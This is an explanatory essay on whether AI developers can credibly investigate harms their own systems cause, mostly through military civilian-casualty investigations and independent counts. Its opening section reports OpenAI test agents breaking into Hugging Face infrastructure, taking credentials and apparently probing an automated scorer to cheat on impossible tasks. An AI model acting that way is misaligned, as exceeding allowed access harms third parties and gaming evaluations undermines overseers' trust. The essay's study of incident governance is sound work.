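# Can AI developers credibly investigate the harms their own systems cause?

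## What makes an investigation of one's own harm credible?

A self-investigation is an inquiry into a harm by the organisation that may have caused it. Armed forces investigate their own air strikes when these may have killed civilians, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to investigate damage done by their systems. Claire Simmons, a lecturer at the British military academy at Sandhurst, quotes a stock joke about the results at the start of the Lieber Institute's *Military Investigations in Armed Conflict* (2024), "We investigated ourselves and found we did nothing wrong." The organisation under suspicion usually holds most of the evidence, such as aircraft video or server logs, and has a large say in how much of it others see.

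An AI developer is a company that builds a model, and a deployer is a company that puts it to use. One firm can be both. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Wei and Heim (2026) use a similar working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and note that the field has not agreed on one. Some of the most serious incidents involve agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. The best evidence about an agent is usually its transcript, the stored record of the instructions the model received and what it wrote and did in one run. The company running the agent normally keeps the transcript.

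A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, shows how a victim can depend on the developer's records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of the company's infrastructure. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events, enough to reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials, but they did not know which model was involved. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in, and its own inquiry had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies needed each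 other's records to link the break-in to OpenAI's agents, but only OpenAI had the transcripts.

Outsiders cannot always do the whole investigation. Jennifer Maddocks, summarising her research in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Series*, writes that the initial inquiry into harm in war normally falls to the armed forces that caused it. Simmons argues that independence matters as a means to an effective investigation, and that soldiers are sometimes the only people who can reach the scene safely or in time. But she adds that an investigator who is subordinate to a suspect, for instance, cannot be expected to act impartially. Similarly, in AI, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that regulations and standards typically give developers and deployers the main responsibility for monitoring their systems, using operational data that outsiders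 lack.

### Accurate and believable

A credible investigation can mean one that is accurate or one that is believable. An investigation is accurate if its findings match what happened, and believable if people who cannot see the evidence have good reason to accept the findings. A hostile public can still reject a believable investigation. Simmons made a related distinction between real and perceived challenges to military investigations in the title of an earlier article, *Whose perception of justice?*.

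Armed forces also officially label a report of civilian deaths "credible" when they accept that it is more likely than not to be true. They are judging their own conduct, so the label cannot settle whether they should be believed.

A finding can be accurate but not credible if outsiders cannot check the evidence behind it. U.S. Africa Command, which runs American military operations in most of Africa, says its casualty figures sometimes differ from those of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) partly because it uses classified reporting. The command may well be right in a given case, but readers without clearance cannot tell whether its count is lower because it has better evidence or because it missed casualties.

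An admission of harm can be believable and still be wrong. Africa Command had long acknowledged that its air strike of 1 April 2018 near El Burr, Somalia, killed a woman and a child. That admission was easy to believe because a military has little to gain from inventing it, but it left out a teenage boy who was also killed. According to the US Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), civil society groups sent in new information, after which the command reviewed the strike footage with new methods, held more interviews and added the boy to the dead.

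Outsiders likewise had good reason to believe OpenAI's first account of who was responsible for the July break-in, but much less reason to believe its account of why it happened. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible and said they had been after the solutions to a test they were taking. Few would doubt the admission, but within days executives elsewhere in AI were demanding more detail (Fortune, 2026). In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their conclusion is not definitive either, since OpenAI set the dates they could examine and they left much of the reading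 to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

### The number, the severity and the cause

That split suggests judging each output of an investigation separately instead of giving the whole investigation one rating. The three most important outputs are the number of harms counted, their assessed severity, and their stated cause.

A count of harm depends on who or what qualifies as harmed. The Department of War counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured by American operations in 2025. It counted none from the military's strikes on boats in Latin American waters, which began that September. The administration describes the victims of those strikes as "narcoterrorists". The Intercept (2026) reported that the strikes had killed more than 220 people by August 2026, and that a senior officer had told a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims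 of human trafficking. An official told the outlet that the claims about the boats had "absolutely no credibility". The dispute is over which of the dead were civilians, so the official count could rise from zero even if no more deaths were discovered.

AI incidents are similarly hard to categorize. The definition of a serious incident in the European Union's AI Act covers only harm that has happened, while the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accept near misses. A problem particular to AI incidents is that it is often unclear what counts as one, so a company could halve its total by merging entries. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that a single model spreads across many people.

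An investigation can misstate the severity of harm even when its total is right. For a strike near Saada, Yemen, on 28 April 2025, the Department of War's table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, while its paragraph on the strike lists 47 killed and 68 injured. Both add up to 115 casualties, but the yearly total of 153 deaths matches the table, so the paragraph presumably has the figures reversed, which understates the deaths by 21. Severity grades are looser in AI. OpenAI described the damage at Hugging Face as a compromise of the whole platform, and rated as less severe the agents' use of four accounts on four other services, two of which they only read from. Such grades can have legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious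 incidents.

The stated cause is the finding that outsiders can least easily check and that matters most for prevention. If OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers, the answers need better protection. Wijk and colleagues found that agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident, which suggests removing such tasks. Armed forces use two kinds of inquiry. An assessment is a short review of whether a strike probably harmed civilians, and a formal investigation is a longer inquiry, ordered by a commander, into how and why it did. American policy also lists identifying the causes of harm as a purpose of assessments, but little of that information is made public. The published entry for the strike on the port of Ras Isa, Yemen, which killed 80 civilians, gives the date, place, casualties and kinds of evidence used, but doesn't explain why the civilians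 died.

### Why armed forces make a useful comparison

Testing whether self-investigators get these things right requires many cases and somebody else's record of the same events. AI has little of either so far, and Wei and Heim note that public incident databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure. Both exist for war. Airwars, which published *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), had already documented the American bombing of Yemen strike by strike when the official figures came out. Its record is an independent tally, meaning a count of harms by a body that neither caused them nor answers to whoever did. Researchers can compare the two lists to see which is closer to the truth and where the other missed victims. The lists do differ, and Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn (2026) argue in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals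 U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the official count for 2025 leaves out dozens of victims.

The comparison has limits. Maddocks notes that the site of a strike may lie behind enemy lines and that witnesses may have fled, whereas an AI company investigating its own servers has no such excuse. But unlike a death, which has a date and a place, some AI harms are so diffuse that only the people affected can bring them to light, as Sidhu and colleagues observe.

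### How a count shrinks

An undercount is a count below the true number of harms, whether or not anyone intended it. Official counts of civilian deaths can end up far too low through a series of ordinary losses, and a simple model makes this easier to see. Before a death enters the official total, somebody must report the event to the military, the military must assess the report, the assessors must accept it, and they must then record that particular death among those the event caused. So:

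**Share of deaths counted = share in events reported × share of those assessed × share of those accepted × share of deaths recorded in accepted events**

Each share is a fraction of the deaths left after the previous step, so the formula requires no assumption that the steps are independent. The shares must be based on deaths rather than events, because a strike that kills fifty people is more likely to be noticed than one that kills a single farmer. The numbers below are invented, starting with a true total of 1,000 deaths.

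| Step | Invented share | Deaths still in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports the event | 0.5 | 500 |
| The military assesses the report | 0.8 | 400 |
| The assessors accept it | 0.3 | 120 |
| They record the death | 0.8 | 96 |

The product is 0.096, so the official total includes less than a tenth of the deaths. None of the four shares looks unreasonable on its own. An officer could defend even the 0.3 by pointing out that many reports contain little detail. Fixing any one step would still leave most deaths uncounted. If the assessors accepted every real death that reached them, the total would be 320, and if the military learned of every event but nothing else changed, it would be 192. A military that kept four-fifths of the deaths at every step would count about 41 per cent of them.

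The Department of War's report for 2025 contains a real example of each step. NGOs told the military about fifteen possible incidents in Yemen that it might otherwise have missed. Officers were still assessing all fifteen in February 2026, so the total of 153 doesn't include any deaths from those incidents. Africa Command reached final decisions on three reports that year and rejected two. The third death at El Burr was lost at the last step, in a strike the command had accepted years before.

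The same model applies to AI: a company has to learn of an incident, review it, accept that its system was responsible and record everyone harmed. The first step may fail as often as it does in war. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents, a figure that leaves out any incidents nobody noticed.

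Some reports are false, however, so a high rejection rate is weak evidence of an undercount. Witnesses can be mistaken, a different air force may have dropped the bomb, and a family may describe a fighter as a civilian. Simmons (2022), in *Investigations into Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, accepts that militaries may check the credibility of an allegation by its source, its detail and whether other evidence supports it, provided that they do not rely on their own records alone, which can also be faulty. Suppose that, along with the 400 real deaths in the example, the assessors looked at reports of 200 deaths that never happened, and rightly rejected them all. They would have accepted 120 of 600 reported deaths, and a critic would see an acceptance rate of 20 per cent, although the rate for real deaths was 30 per cent. If they had instead accepted and recorded 50 of the false deaths, the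 official total would have risen from 96 to 146, which is closer to 1,000, without including any more of the real deaths.

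## How do militaries investigate the civilian deaths they cause?

In the US military, the command that carried out a strike usually decides whether to accept a report that the strike killed civilians. Most operations abroad fall under a combatant command, a headquarters responsible for a region, such as Central Command for the Middle East. The current rules are in *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), a department-wide instruction from the Department of Defense. Commanders can delegate many of the decisions, but they remain accountable for their operations.

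| Stage | Who does the work | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage check | Aircrews, troops and intelligence analysts | They must pass on any sign of civilian casualties | Strike video, imagery, the pre-strike damage estimate |
| Initial review | A casualty cell, or another unit the commander picks | The commander or a delegate, on whether to go on | The report itself, records of operations |
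| Assessment | The cell or another unit | The commander or a delegate, who approves the result | Operational records, video, intelligence, outside information |
| Formal investigation | An investigating officer | A commander, who orders it | The same, sometimes with interviews and a site visit |

### Matching a report to a strike

A military may first learn from its own people that a strike killed civilians. After a strike, the force responsible carries out a combat assessment, mainly to check whether the weapon had its intended effect. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022) explains that analysts also compare the damage outside the target with what planners had predicted. That comparison was optional until 2019. A pilot or analyst who thinks the strike harmed a civilian has to tell the command's civilian harm assessment cell,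 a team with expertise in intelligence, weapons and civil-military relations. The cell should include people who know the region and its language, and it can consult the command's lawyers.

Aircraft cameras cannot see under a collapsed roof, however, so the command may well hear about the family from a relative, a journalist or an NGO. McNerney and colleagues cite an official review in which outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties the department identified from 2015 to 2017. Africa Command takes reports through an online form in several languages. According to the Department of War, the command acted on six reports in 2025, two from the form and four from open sources such as news and social media.

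The cell needs a date, a time, a specific location, and some indication that people were hurt and that American forces may have been responsible. If any of this is missing, the cell should ask the sender for it if possible.

In the initial review, which comes next, reviewers look for duplicate reports, then search the military's records for an operation close enough in place and time to explain the deaths. They have some freedom over how widely to look, since the instruction asks only for "appropriately sized" windows. Those windows determine the search frame, the set of records an investigator decides to look through. If a neighbour says the house fell on Tuesday night and the log records the strike just after midnight on Wednesday, a search limited to Tuesday will miss it. If reviewers find no matching operation, they can recommend stopping there, and the commander or a delegate decides.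 NGOs usually cannot repeat the search, because they see strike records only when the military releases them.

### More likely than not

If the review finds a possible match, the command can move on to an assessment. Nobody directly involved in the event may work on the assessment, which presumably rules out the crew that dropped the bomb. But the assessors can come from the same command, and the commander in charge of the operations they are judging may be the one who approves their result.

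Assessors should consider all reasonably available information, including from outside the government, but the amount varies widely in practice. The Department of War's report on 2025 includes an assessment of a January 2018 ground operation that killed eight civilians at Al Baghdadi, Iraq, for which assessors had witness interviews and site visits. For the three Yemen strikes in the same report, they had neither because the area was contested, so they relied on American intelligence, imagery and open sources. The department describes the evidence in all four cases as "a significant amount of reliable information", so the phrase is little help in judging how good the evidence was.

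The assessors then have to decide whether American operations "more likely than not" harmed civilians. Officials told McNerney and colleagues that they read this as a probability of 51 per cent. Under the instruction, assessors should accept a report if there is reason to believe American forces killed or injured civilians, unless the other information gives greater reason to believe they did not. They don't need imagery to accept it. In the example, a neighbour's detailed account and a matching strike could be enough even if the video showed only a roof falling in, because a collapsed roof is no reason to think the house was empty. McNerney and colleagues found that assessors often wanted more evidence than this before accepting a report, at least under the earlier rules.

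Even assessors who apply the test perfectly can end up with the wrong total. If ten reports each describe one death and each has a 40 per cent chance of being true, about four of the deaths are probably real, but the assessors will count none. If each report had a 60 per cent chance, they would count all ten deaths when only about six were real. These errors can cancel out, but assessors will tend to undercount deaths where most of the evidence is thin.

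Once they accept a report, the assessors estimate how many civilians died and how many were injured. If they can't settle on a number, they can give a range or only its upper end. Their finding doesn't imply that anyone broke the law, because the law of war permits some attacks that kill civilians.

The military closes reports that fail the test, and older official documents call them "not credible". In its report on 2021, the Department of War explained that this meant the available information did not support a finding that American operations had probably caused civilian casualties, for example because the military had carried out no operation at the reported time or place, or because assessors believed that the dead were enemy fighters. A true report could therefore be labelled "not credible" if it named the wrong village.

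The command must reopen a closed assessment, or start a formal investigation, if new information could change the result or if something else casts serious doubt on it. In 2021, someone used the online form to submit new information about a May 2018 joint operation with Somali forces. Africa Command reopened the case and reached the same conclusion. The instruction also directs commands to publish the status and results of their reports at least quarterly, with a tracking number for each incident, though they can withhold material for reasons such as security.

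### Formal investigations

Formal investigations in recent joint operations have most often followed Army Regulation 15-6, according to McNerney and colleagues. A commander signs an order appointing an investigating officer, who gathers the facts in detail and makes recommendations. The commander might do this because an assessment left questions open, someone may have broken the rules, or the case is unusually complex or significant. The choice is largely the commander's, because the instruction lists circumstances in which an investigation "may be appropriate" but doesn't set a number of deaths that would require one. If credible evidence of a crime emerges during an assessment, the assessors must stop, preserve the evidence and notify military criminal investigators.

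Investigations used to be the normal response to possible civilian casualties. Several commanders in Afghanistan ordered one for every incident so they could learn from each one. The war against Islamic State then brought far more reports, many from outside the military, and from about 2014 the US Defense Department developed a shorter assessment to keep up. McNerney and colleagues concluded that assessments were faster but left commanders without the detail they needed to learn from individual incidents.

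The longer procedure can include site inspections. After a coalition air strike on west Mosul in March 2017 killed 101 civilians sheltering at the bottom of a building, the military inspected the site twice. Such visits were rare in that war, partly because the United States had few ground troops to protect the investigators. Africa Command opened formal investigations into two of its six reports in 2025, a high share but a small number.

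The department also has discretion over what it publishes about its investigations. It has released some reports in redacted form, only the executive summary of others, and nothing from the rest. Service members told McNerney and colleagues that even the units involved in an incident usually never saw the results.

### The annual report to Congress

Whatever commands publish themselves, the department must report to Congress every year. Section 1057 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2018 sets a deadline of 1 May for a report on civilian casualties from the previous year's operations. The report has to list each operation that the department has confirmed, or reasonably suspects, to have harmed civilians, with its date, location and type, and the number of civilians and enemy fighters killed and injured. It must also cover:

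- how the department investigates allegations, including its use of witnesses and NGO reports
- what it did to reduce harm, and any payments or other help it gave to victims
- the general reasons why its figures differ from those of NGOs
- changes to the figures for earlier years

The department can add a classified annex, but the public version must address every item on the list.

Congress has since asked for more detail, through an amendment in the defence act for 2023. According to the *Reference Guide*, a history of the legislation by the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), the amendment requires the specific justification for each strike, separate figures for men, women and children, summaries of completed assessments, and information about whether the department interviewed witnesses or visited the site.

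The report on 2025 meets some of these demands better than others. It discloses the lack of interviews and site visits in Yemen, which lets readers see a weakness in the evidence. But it justifies all three strikes with the same few words about using "strike authorities against a declared hostile force", and its public text does not give the numbers of men, women and children among the 153 dead.

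The count also includes only casualties from weapons that American forces operated, so it would exclude those from an ally's bomb even if American intelligence had helped to aim it. The reports can come out long after the events they cover. In March 2024, more than ten months after the deadline, the Department of War was still preparing its report on 2022. The report on 2025 came out in August 2026.

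### The 2022 plan and the cuts

Much of this procedure is recent. When McNerney and colleagues finished their research in 2021, practice varied between commands, and the commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific had no final procedures for assessing civilian casualties. In January 2022 Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, ordered a plan to fix such problems, and the Department of Defense published its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* that August. The plan provided for the assessment cells and for specialist officers at the commands. It also called for "red teams" to challenge planners' assumptions and help prevent strikes on the wrong target, and for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train staff and study past cases. The department was supposed to complete 133 actions under eleven objectives by the end of September 2025.

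The Department of War did not fully achieve any of the eleven objectives, according to a report by its internal watchdog dated 13 May (Department of War Inspector General, 2026). By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven and partly completed four, although the report's appendix gives the split as six and five. Most commands had set up cells.

Some of the problems predated the cuts. A steering committee of senior officials did not assign offices to lead each action until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. Only a few commands had practised using their cells, and the cells' staff lacked training. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, had issued guidance on assessments, but it lacked the minimum standards the plan called for, such as a standard list of questions. Two commands could therefore follow the guidance and still ask different questions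 about similar deaths.

In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing or greatly reducing the centre. The Army also proposed scrapping the plan and the instruction behind the procedure. By April 2026 the Secretary of War had not announced a decision, but much of the programme had already lapsed. The steering committee had stopped meeting, and many of the specialist staff had left or moved to other jobs. One command told the inspector general that it had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. The Army had stopped paying for a database meant to hold every command's civilian harm records in a standard form, which testers had found was not yet usable. According to the centre's annual report (Department of War, 2026), the centre was down to nine people by the end of September 2025, though some commands had kept part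 of their staff. The written rules may therefore not describe what now happens to a report.

The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and to follow. Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary of War for Policy, had argued in a December 2025 reply to a draft that the department was obeying the law because it had named a senior official for civilian casualty policy and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. He said a review of the centre would finish by the end of January 2026 and a review of the policy by the end of that year. The Joint Staff also said the department complied, and asked the inspector general to remove several criticisms.

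Neither reply changed the main finding. The inspector general pointed out that the law requires the senior official to oversee compliance, so appointing one is not enough, and that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence for its objections. Colby's argument about the centre has a similar weakness, because the law gives the centre nine purposes and the abandoned database was designed to help it meet three of them. But the evaluation was limited, because policy officials refused to let the inspectors watch a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress.

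Critics thought the inspector general had been too lenient. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash", The Intercept (2026) reported. An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the findings revealed actual violations of policy and law. It also noted doubts about the office's political independence after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told an Army leader that the department was "in violation of the law right now", according to *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* in Army Times. In a letter that July, quoted by The Intercept, ten Democratic lawmakers said only that the administration was "potentially" breaking the law.

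### Israel and the Saudi-led coalition

During the 2014 Gaza war, Israel's military set up a General Staff fact-finding mechanism, in which officers from outside the relevant chain of command collect evidence about exceptional incidents. They pass it to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The arrangement can produce quick results. After Israeli strikes killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, the military published its main findings and dismissed two officers within days. But the Military Advocate General also advises the armed forces on the legality of their operations, so the office may have to judge conduct it approved. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem has long criticised this double role, and in 2016 it stopped referring complaints to the military justice system, which it accused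 of whitewashing.

The Saudi-led coalition in Yemen created a single investigative body for all its members, the Joint Incidents Assessment Team, in 2016. The team draws its staff from coalition countries and presents its conclusions mainly as short summaries at press conferences, so outsiders can rarely examine the evidence. It has cleared the coalition in most of the cases it has announced. One exception was the August 2018 air strike on a bus in Dahyan, which killed dozens of children. The coalition first defended the strike as legitimate. About three weeks later, the team acknowledged mistakes and recommended holding those responsible to account, though any punishment was up to the member states.

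McNerney and colleagues report that from about October 2017 to November 2019, American advisers to the coalition used weekly reports to record the civilian casualties they observed from its operations. The reports generally went no higher than the American air command in the region, unless a case involved, for example, many casualties or a violation of the law of war. This record was not independent either, since the United States was supplying the coalition with weapons and intelligence.

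## How far apart are military and independent counts, and which is more accurate?

The American-led coalition that has fought Islamic State in Iraq and Syria since 2014 accepts that it killed 1,475 civilians. *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, Airwars' running tally of the same war, estimates 8,264 to 13,360. Researchers who visited bombed streets found that the coalition had missed most of the deaths there, and their work suggests that Airwars missed many as well.

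### How Airwars and Amnesty count

Airwars, a London nonprofit, works mostly from a distance. Its researchers search local-language news and social media every day for reports of civilian deaths, according to Airwars' *Casualty Recording*. They save copies of what they find, write up each incident and try to locate it on a map. Airwars says each assessed incident then goes through at least three rounds of review.

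The researchers also grade every incident. The definitions below come from Airwars' *Methodology*, and the numbers are for coalition actions in Iraq and Syria.

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or Fair | Confirmed: a military has accepted responsibility. Fair: two or more credible sources, and a likely or confirmed strike nearby on that date | 1,561 | 8,264–13,360 |
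| Weak | A single source, often with a confirmed strike nearby | 435 | 2,397–2,821 |
| Contested | Sources blame different forces | 784 | 7,879–12,584 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, another force was probably responsible, or the incident probably harmed no civilians | 229 | 693–1,076 |

Only the top row goes into the headline estimate. Each grade has a range because sources often disagree about how many people died in a strike. Airwars records a low and a high figure for each incident, then adds up the lows and the highs separately. For example, it lists one to three civilians killed in a raid in Raqqa province on 23 December 2025. The true number could be higher than the headline maximum, which leaves out contested incidents and any death that nobody reported. The contested incidents would roughly double the minimum if the coalition turned out to be responsible for all of them.

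Airwars' figures also depend partly on what militaries report. Airwars grades an incident "Confirmed" when a military admits it. To grade one "Fair", its researchers need to know of a strike nearby, and much of their information about strikes comes from coalition announcements. These generally named only the largest town in the area, so the researchers could easily blame the coalition for a bomb that an Iraqi aircraft dropped a few streets from a coalition strike.

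Amnesty International checked many such reports on the ground in Raqqa, the Syrian city that the coalition helped to capture from Islamic State between June and October 2017. In four visits totalling about two months, its researchers investigated more than 200 strike sites and interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors. Weapons experts identified bombs and shells, and over 3,000 online volunteers went through satellite images to work out when each of more than 11,000 buildings was hit. Researchers could then compare the date a survivor remembered with the date the house was destroyed.

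Amnesty International and Airwars combined their records into almost 500 incidents in which local sources had reported more than 3,000 civilian deaths. They judged a little over half of those deaths credible, which gave the total in Airwars' *At least 1,600 civilians died in US-led Coalition actions at Raqqa* (2019). The coalition had admitted 159 deaths. The researchers had names for more than 1,000 of the victims, and Amnesty had directly verified 641 of them in the city. Those 641 alone are four times the coalition's figure.

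A coalition spokesperson replied that Amnesty had sent 86 new allegations. The coalition had already either accepted 43 of these or rejected them for not matching its strike records, and it wanted more detail on the rest. The official total for Raqqa later rose by three, to 162, according to The World's *Pentagon's civilian death count was off by a factor of 10*. Just Security puts the department's figure for all of Iraq and Syria in 2017 at about 864, little more than half of the independent count for Raqqa alone.

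### The counts side by side

The military and independent counts for Raqqa are unusually comparable because both cover civilians killed by the same forces over the same months. In other comparisons, the two counts often cover different things.

Airwars' *Pentagon annual report declares 85 civilian deaths in recent US actions* (2021) compares an official count of 23 civilian deaths from all American operations in 2020 with an independent count of at least 102. But the larger number includes 89 deaths that the United Nations attributed to all international forces in Afghanistan, where the official count was 20. Afghanistan accounts for 69 of the 79 deaths in the gap, and other countries' forces presumably caused some of those 69, although Americans made up the great majority of the international forces. In Somalia, Iraq and Syria together, the official count was 2 and the independent count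 was at least 13. Neither side found any civilian deaths in Yemen.

Timing can also exaggerate a gap. For Iraq and Syria in 2018, Mother Jones' *When It Comes to Counting Dead Civilians* gives an official count of 42 and an Airwars count of more than 800. The official report included no strikes from November or December, and in November Airwars was recording the heaviest civilian harm since the capture of Raqqa. The military was also still investigating 28 other events. It had therefore not yet accepted or rejected some of the deaths Airwars counted.

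In 2025 the military and independent counts differed mainly over who counts as a civilian. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Costs of War Project at Brown University found that American strikes in Yemen killed 208 civilians and wounded 341 that year, while the official figures were 153 and 243. The gap of 55 deaths is small compared with those in earlier campaigns, and the fifteen incidents that Central Command was still assessing could close some or all of it. The boat strikes make a bigger difference because the official total includes no deaths from them. Annie Shiel of CIVIC told Responsible Statecraft that these strikes killed more than 100 people in 2025 by the government's own count, and she regards all of them as civilians.

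The official count for Iraq and Syria in 2025 is also zero. Airwars lists six alleged incidents there between 19 November and 23 December alone, with eight to ten civilians reported killed. Some were joint raids with local forces, who may have fired the fatal shots.

For Somalia, the independent count covered fewer strikes than the official one. By May 2020 the United States had admitted four civilian deaths since early 2017. Amnesty had found 21, but it had looked closely at only nine of the scores of strikes in that period, so a count covering every strike might have widened the gap. The Intercept's *Pentagon Undercounts Civilian Casualties in New Report, Experts Say* reports that in Yemen during Donald Trump's first term, the military admitted as few as 13 deaths, while Airwars estimated 76 to 154. Official counts leave out CIA attacks, which may explain part of that difference.

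Britain's claim that its strikes on Islamic State killed more than 4,000 fighters and one civilian is the hardest to believe. Airwars and The Guardian tested it using incidents in which the coalition had already accepted killing civilians but had not said whose aircraft were involved. They compared the date, place and target of each incident with British statements about individual strikes. Airwars' *Year-long investigation identifies dozens of civilians killed in likely UK strikes* describes 41 initial matches. Several researchers then graded their confidence in each match and kept eight, in which at least 32 civilians died.

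The Ministry of Defence declined to discuss individual cases and said it had seen no indication of civilian casualties. Since the coalition accepts the deaths, the only question is whose aircraft dropped the bombs, which the ministry should be able to answer from its own records. But those records may be poor. According to Airwars, neither the ministry nor the coalition had properly recorded even the one death that Britain admits. Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm 'risks undermining public confidence'* reports that in January 2026 a tribunal upheld the ministry's refusal to release documents about that death, but the judges added that Britain's lack of any published procedure could undermine public confidence.

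| Campaign | Official deaths | Independent deaths | Do the scopes match? | How much of the gap is definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria since 2014 | 1,475 | 8,264–13,360 | Yes | Probably little |
| Raqqa, June to October 2017 | 159, later 162 | At least 1,600 | Yes | Probably little |
| Iraq and Syria, 2018 | 42 | Over 800 | No, the official figure lacks two months | Little, but timing explains part |
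| All US operations, 2020 | 23 | At least 102 | No, the Afghan figure covers all international forces | Some of the 69 deaths in Afghanistan |
| Yemen, Trump's first term | 13 | 76–154 | Perhaps not, official counts omit the CIA | Unknown |
| Somalia, early 2017 to May 2020 | 4 | 21 | No, the independent count covers nine strikes | None, the mismatch narrows the gap |
| Somalia, 2020 | 1 | 7–13 | Yes | Probably little |
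| British strikes on Islamic State | 1 | At least 32 | No, the independent count covers eight strikes | None, the dispute is over whose aircraft it was |
| US strikes in Yemen, 2025 | 153 | 208 | Yes | Probably little, but 15 incidents were still open |
| US boat strikes, 2025 | 0 | Over 100 | Yes | All of it |

No campaign of 2026 can go in the table yet, because the largest one, the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February, has no official American total. Human Rights Watch (2026) expects those deaths to appear in next year's report. Independent groups' totals disagree. Human Rights Activists in Iran, a group based in the United States, counted at least 1,443 civilians killed by 23 March, according to Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026). By 7 April its count was 1,701 civilians and 714 unclassified dead, according to NIAC's *Civilian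 Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*. Hengaw, a group based in Norway, counted fewer civilians but more than twice as many deaths overall in *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026), because it counted over 6,600 military dead where Human Rights Activists in Iran counted 1,221. These totals combine American and Israeli strikes, so an official count of American strikes alone will not be directly comparable with any of them.

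The best-documented incident of that war is the strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 100 children on the war's first day. Airwars published the names and ages of the dead. Five months later, the US military had not accepted responsibility, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in an internal American investigation who said the military knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so its account needs independent confirmation.

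### Could the official figures be right?

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition against Islamic State, argued in 2017 that reports of civilian casualties in the war were "vastly inflated". He said the coalition's critics couldn't assess casualties in as much detail as the coalition could, and often relied on thin information from questionable sources. He was right that outsiders lack strike logs and aircraft video. A strike log can show that no coalition aircraft was near a village, which Facebook posts can't establish.

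An article in The Conversation calls the figures of Airwars and Action on Armed Violence, another monitoring group, "flawed and misleading", partly because they keep no running total of combatant deaths alongside the civilian ones. A combatant total would help readers judge how selective the bombing was, but its absence doesn't make the civilian count wrong. A more serious problem for the count is that some of the people listed as civilians may have been fighters, since Islamic State's members often lived among civilians.

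For the official figure of 1,475 to be correct, about 82 per cent of the deaths in Airwars' minimum count would have to be invented, caused by another force, or deaths of fighters. For the coalition's count in Raqqa to be correct, Amnesty would have to be wrong about at least 479 of the 641 people whose names it had verified in person.

Most of the disagreement in Iraq and Syria is about which incidents to count. The coalition accepts 368 incidents, with an average of four deaths each, while Airwars lists 1,561, with an average of just over five by its minimum count. If the coalition accepted every incident on Airwars' list but kept its own average, its total would be about 6,250, most of the way to Airwars' minimum total.

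In November 2016 the official total was 119 deaths and Airwars' minimum was 1,787, a ratio of fifteen to one, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Civilian Casualty Toll in ISIS War a Fraction of Independent Estimates*. The ratio has since fallen to between five and six to one, mainly because the military later accepted many more deaths. An official count made during a war is therefore a poor guide to the same military's eventual figure, and an even poorer guide to the true toll.

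### Visiting the strike sites

Comparing two lists of deaths shows where they disagree, but not how many deaths are missing from both. Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, an investigation for The New York Times Magazine, avoided this problem by starting from air strikes. They chose three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of the larger town of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They visited the site of every air strike carried out there under Islamic State's rule, 103 in all, including those that had killed nobody. This let them calculate the rate of civilian deaths per strike, which a list of reported deaths can't provide.

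They went street by street, using satellite images from before and after to make sure they didn't miss any damaged buildings. They excluded buildings wrecked in ground fighting or demolished by neighbours taking revenge on Islamic State families. At each site they interviewed witnesses, looked for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and checked every reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers.

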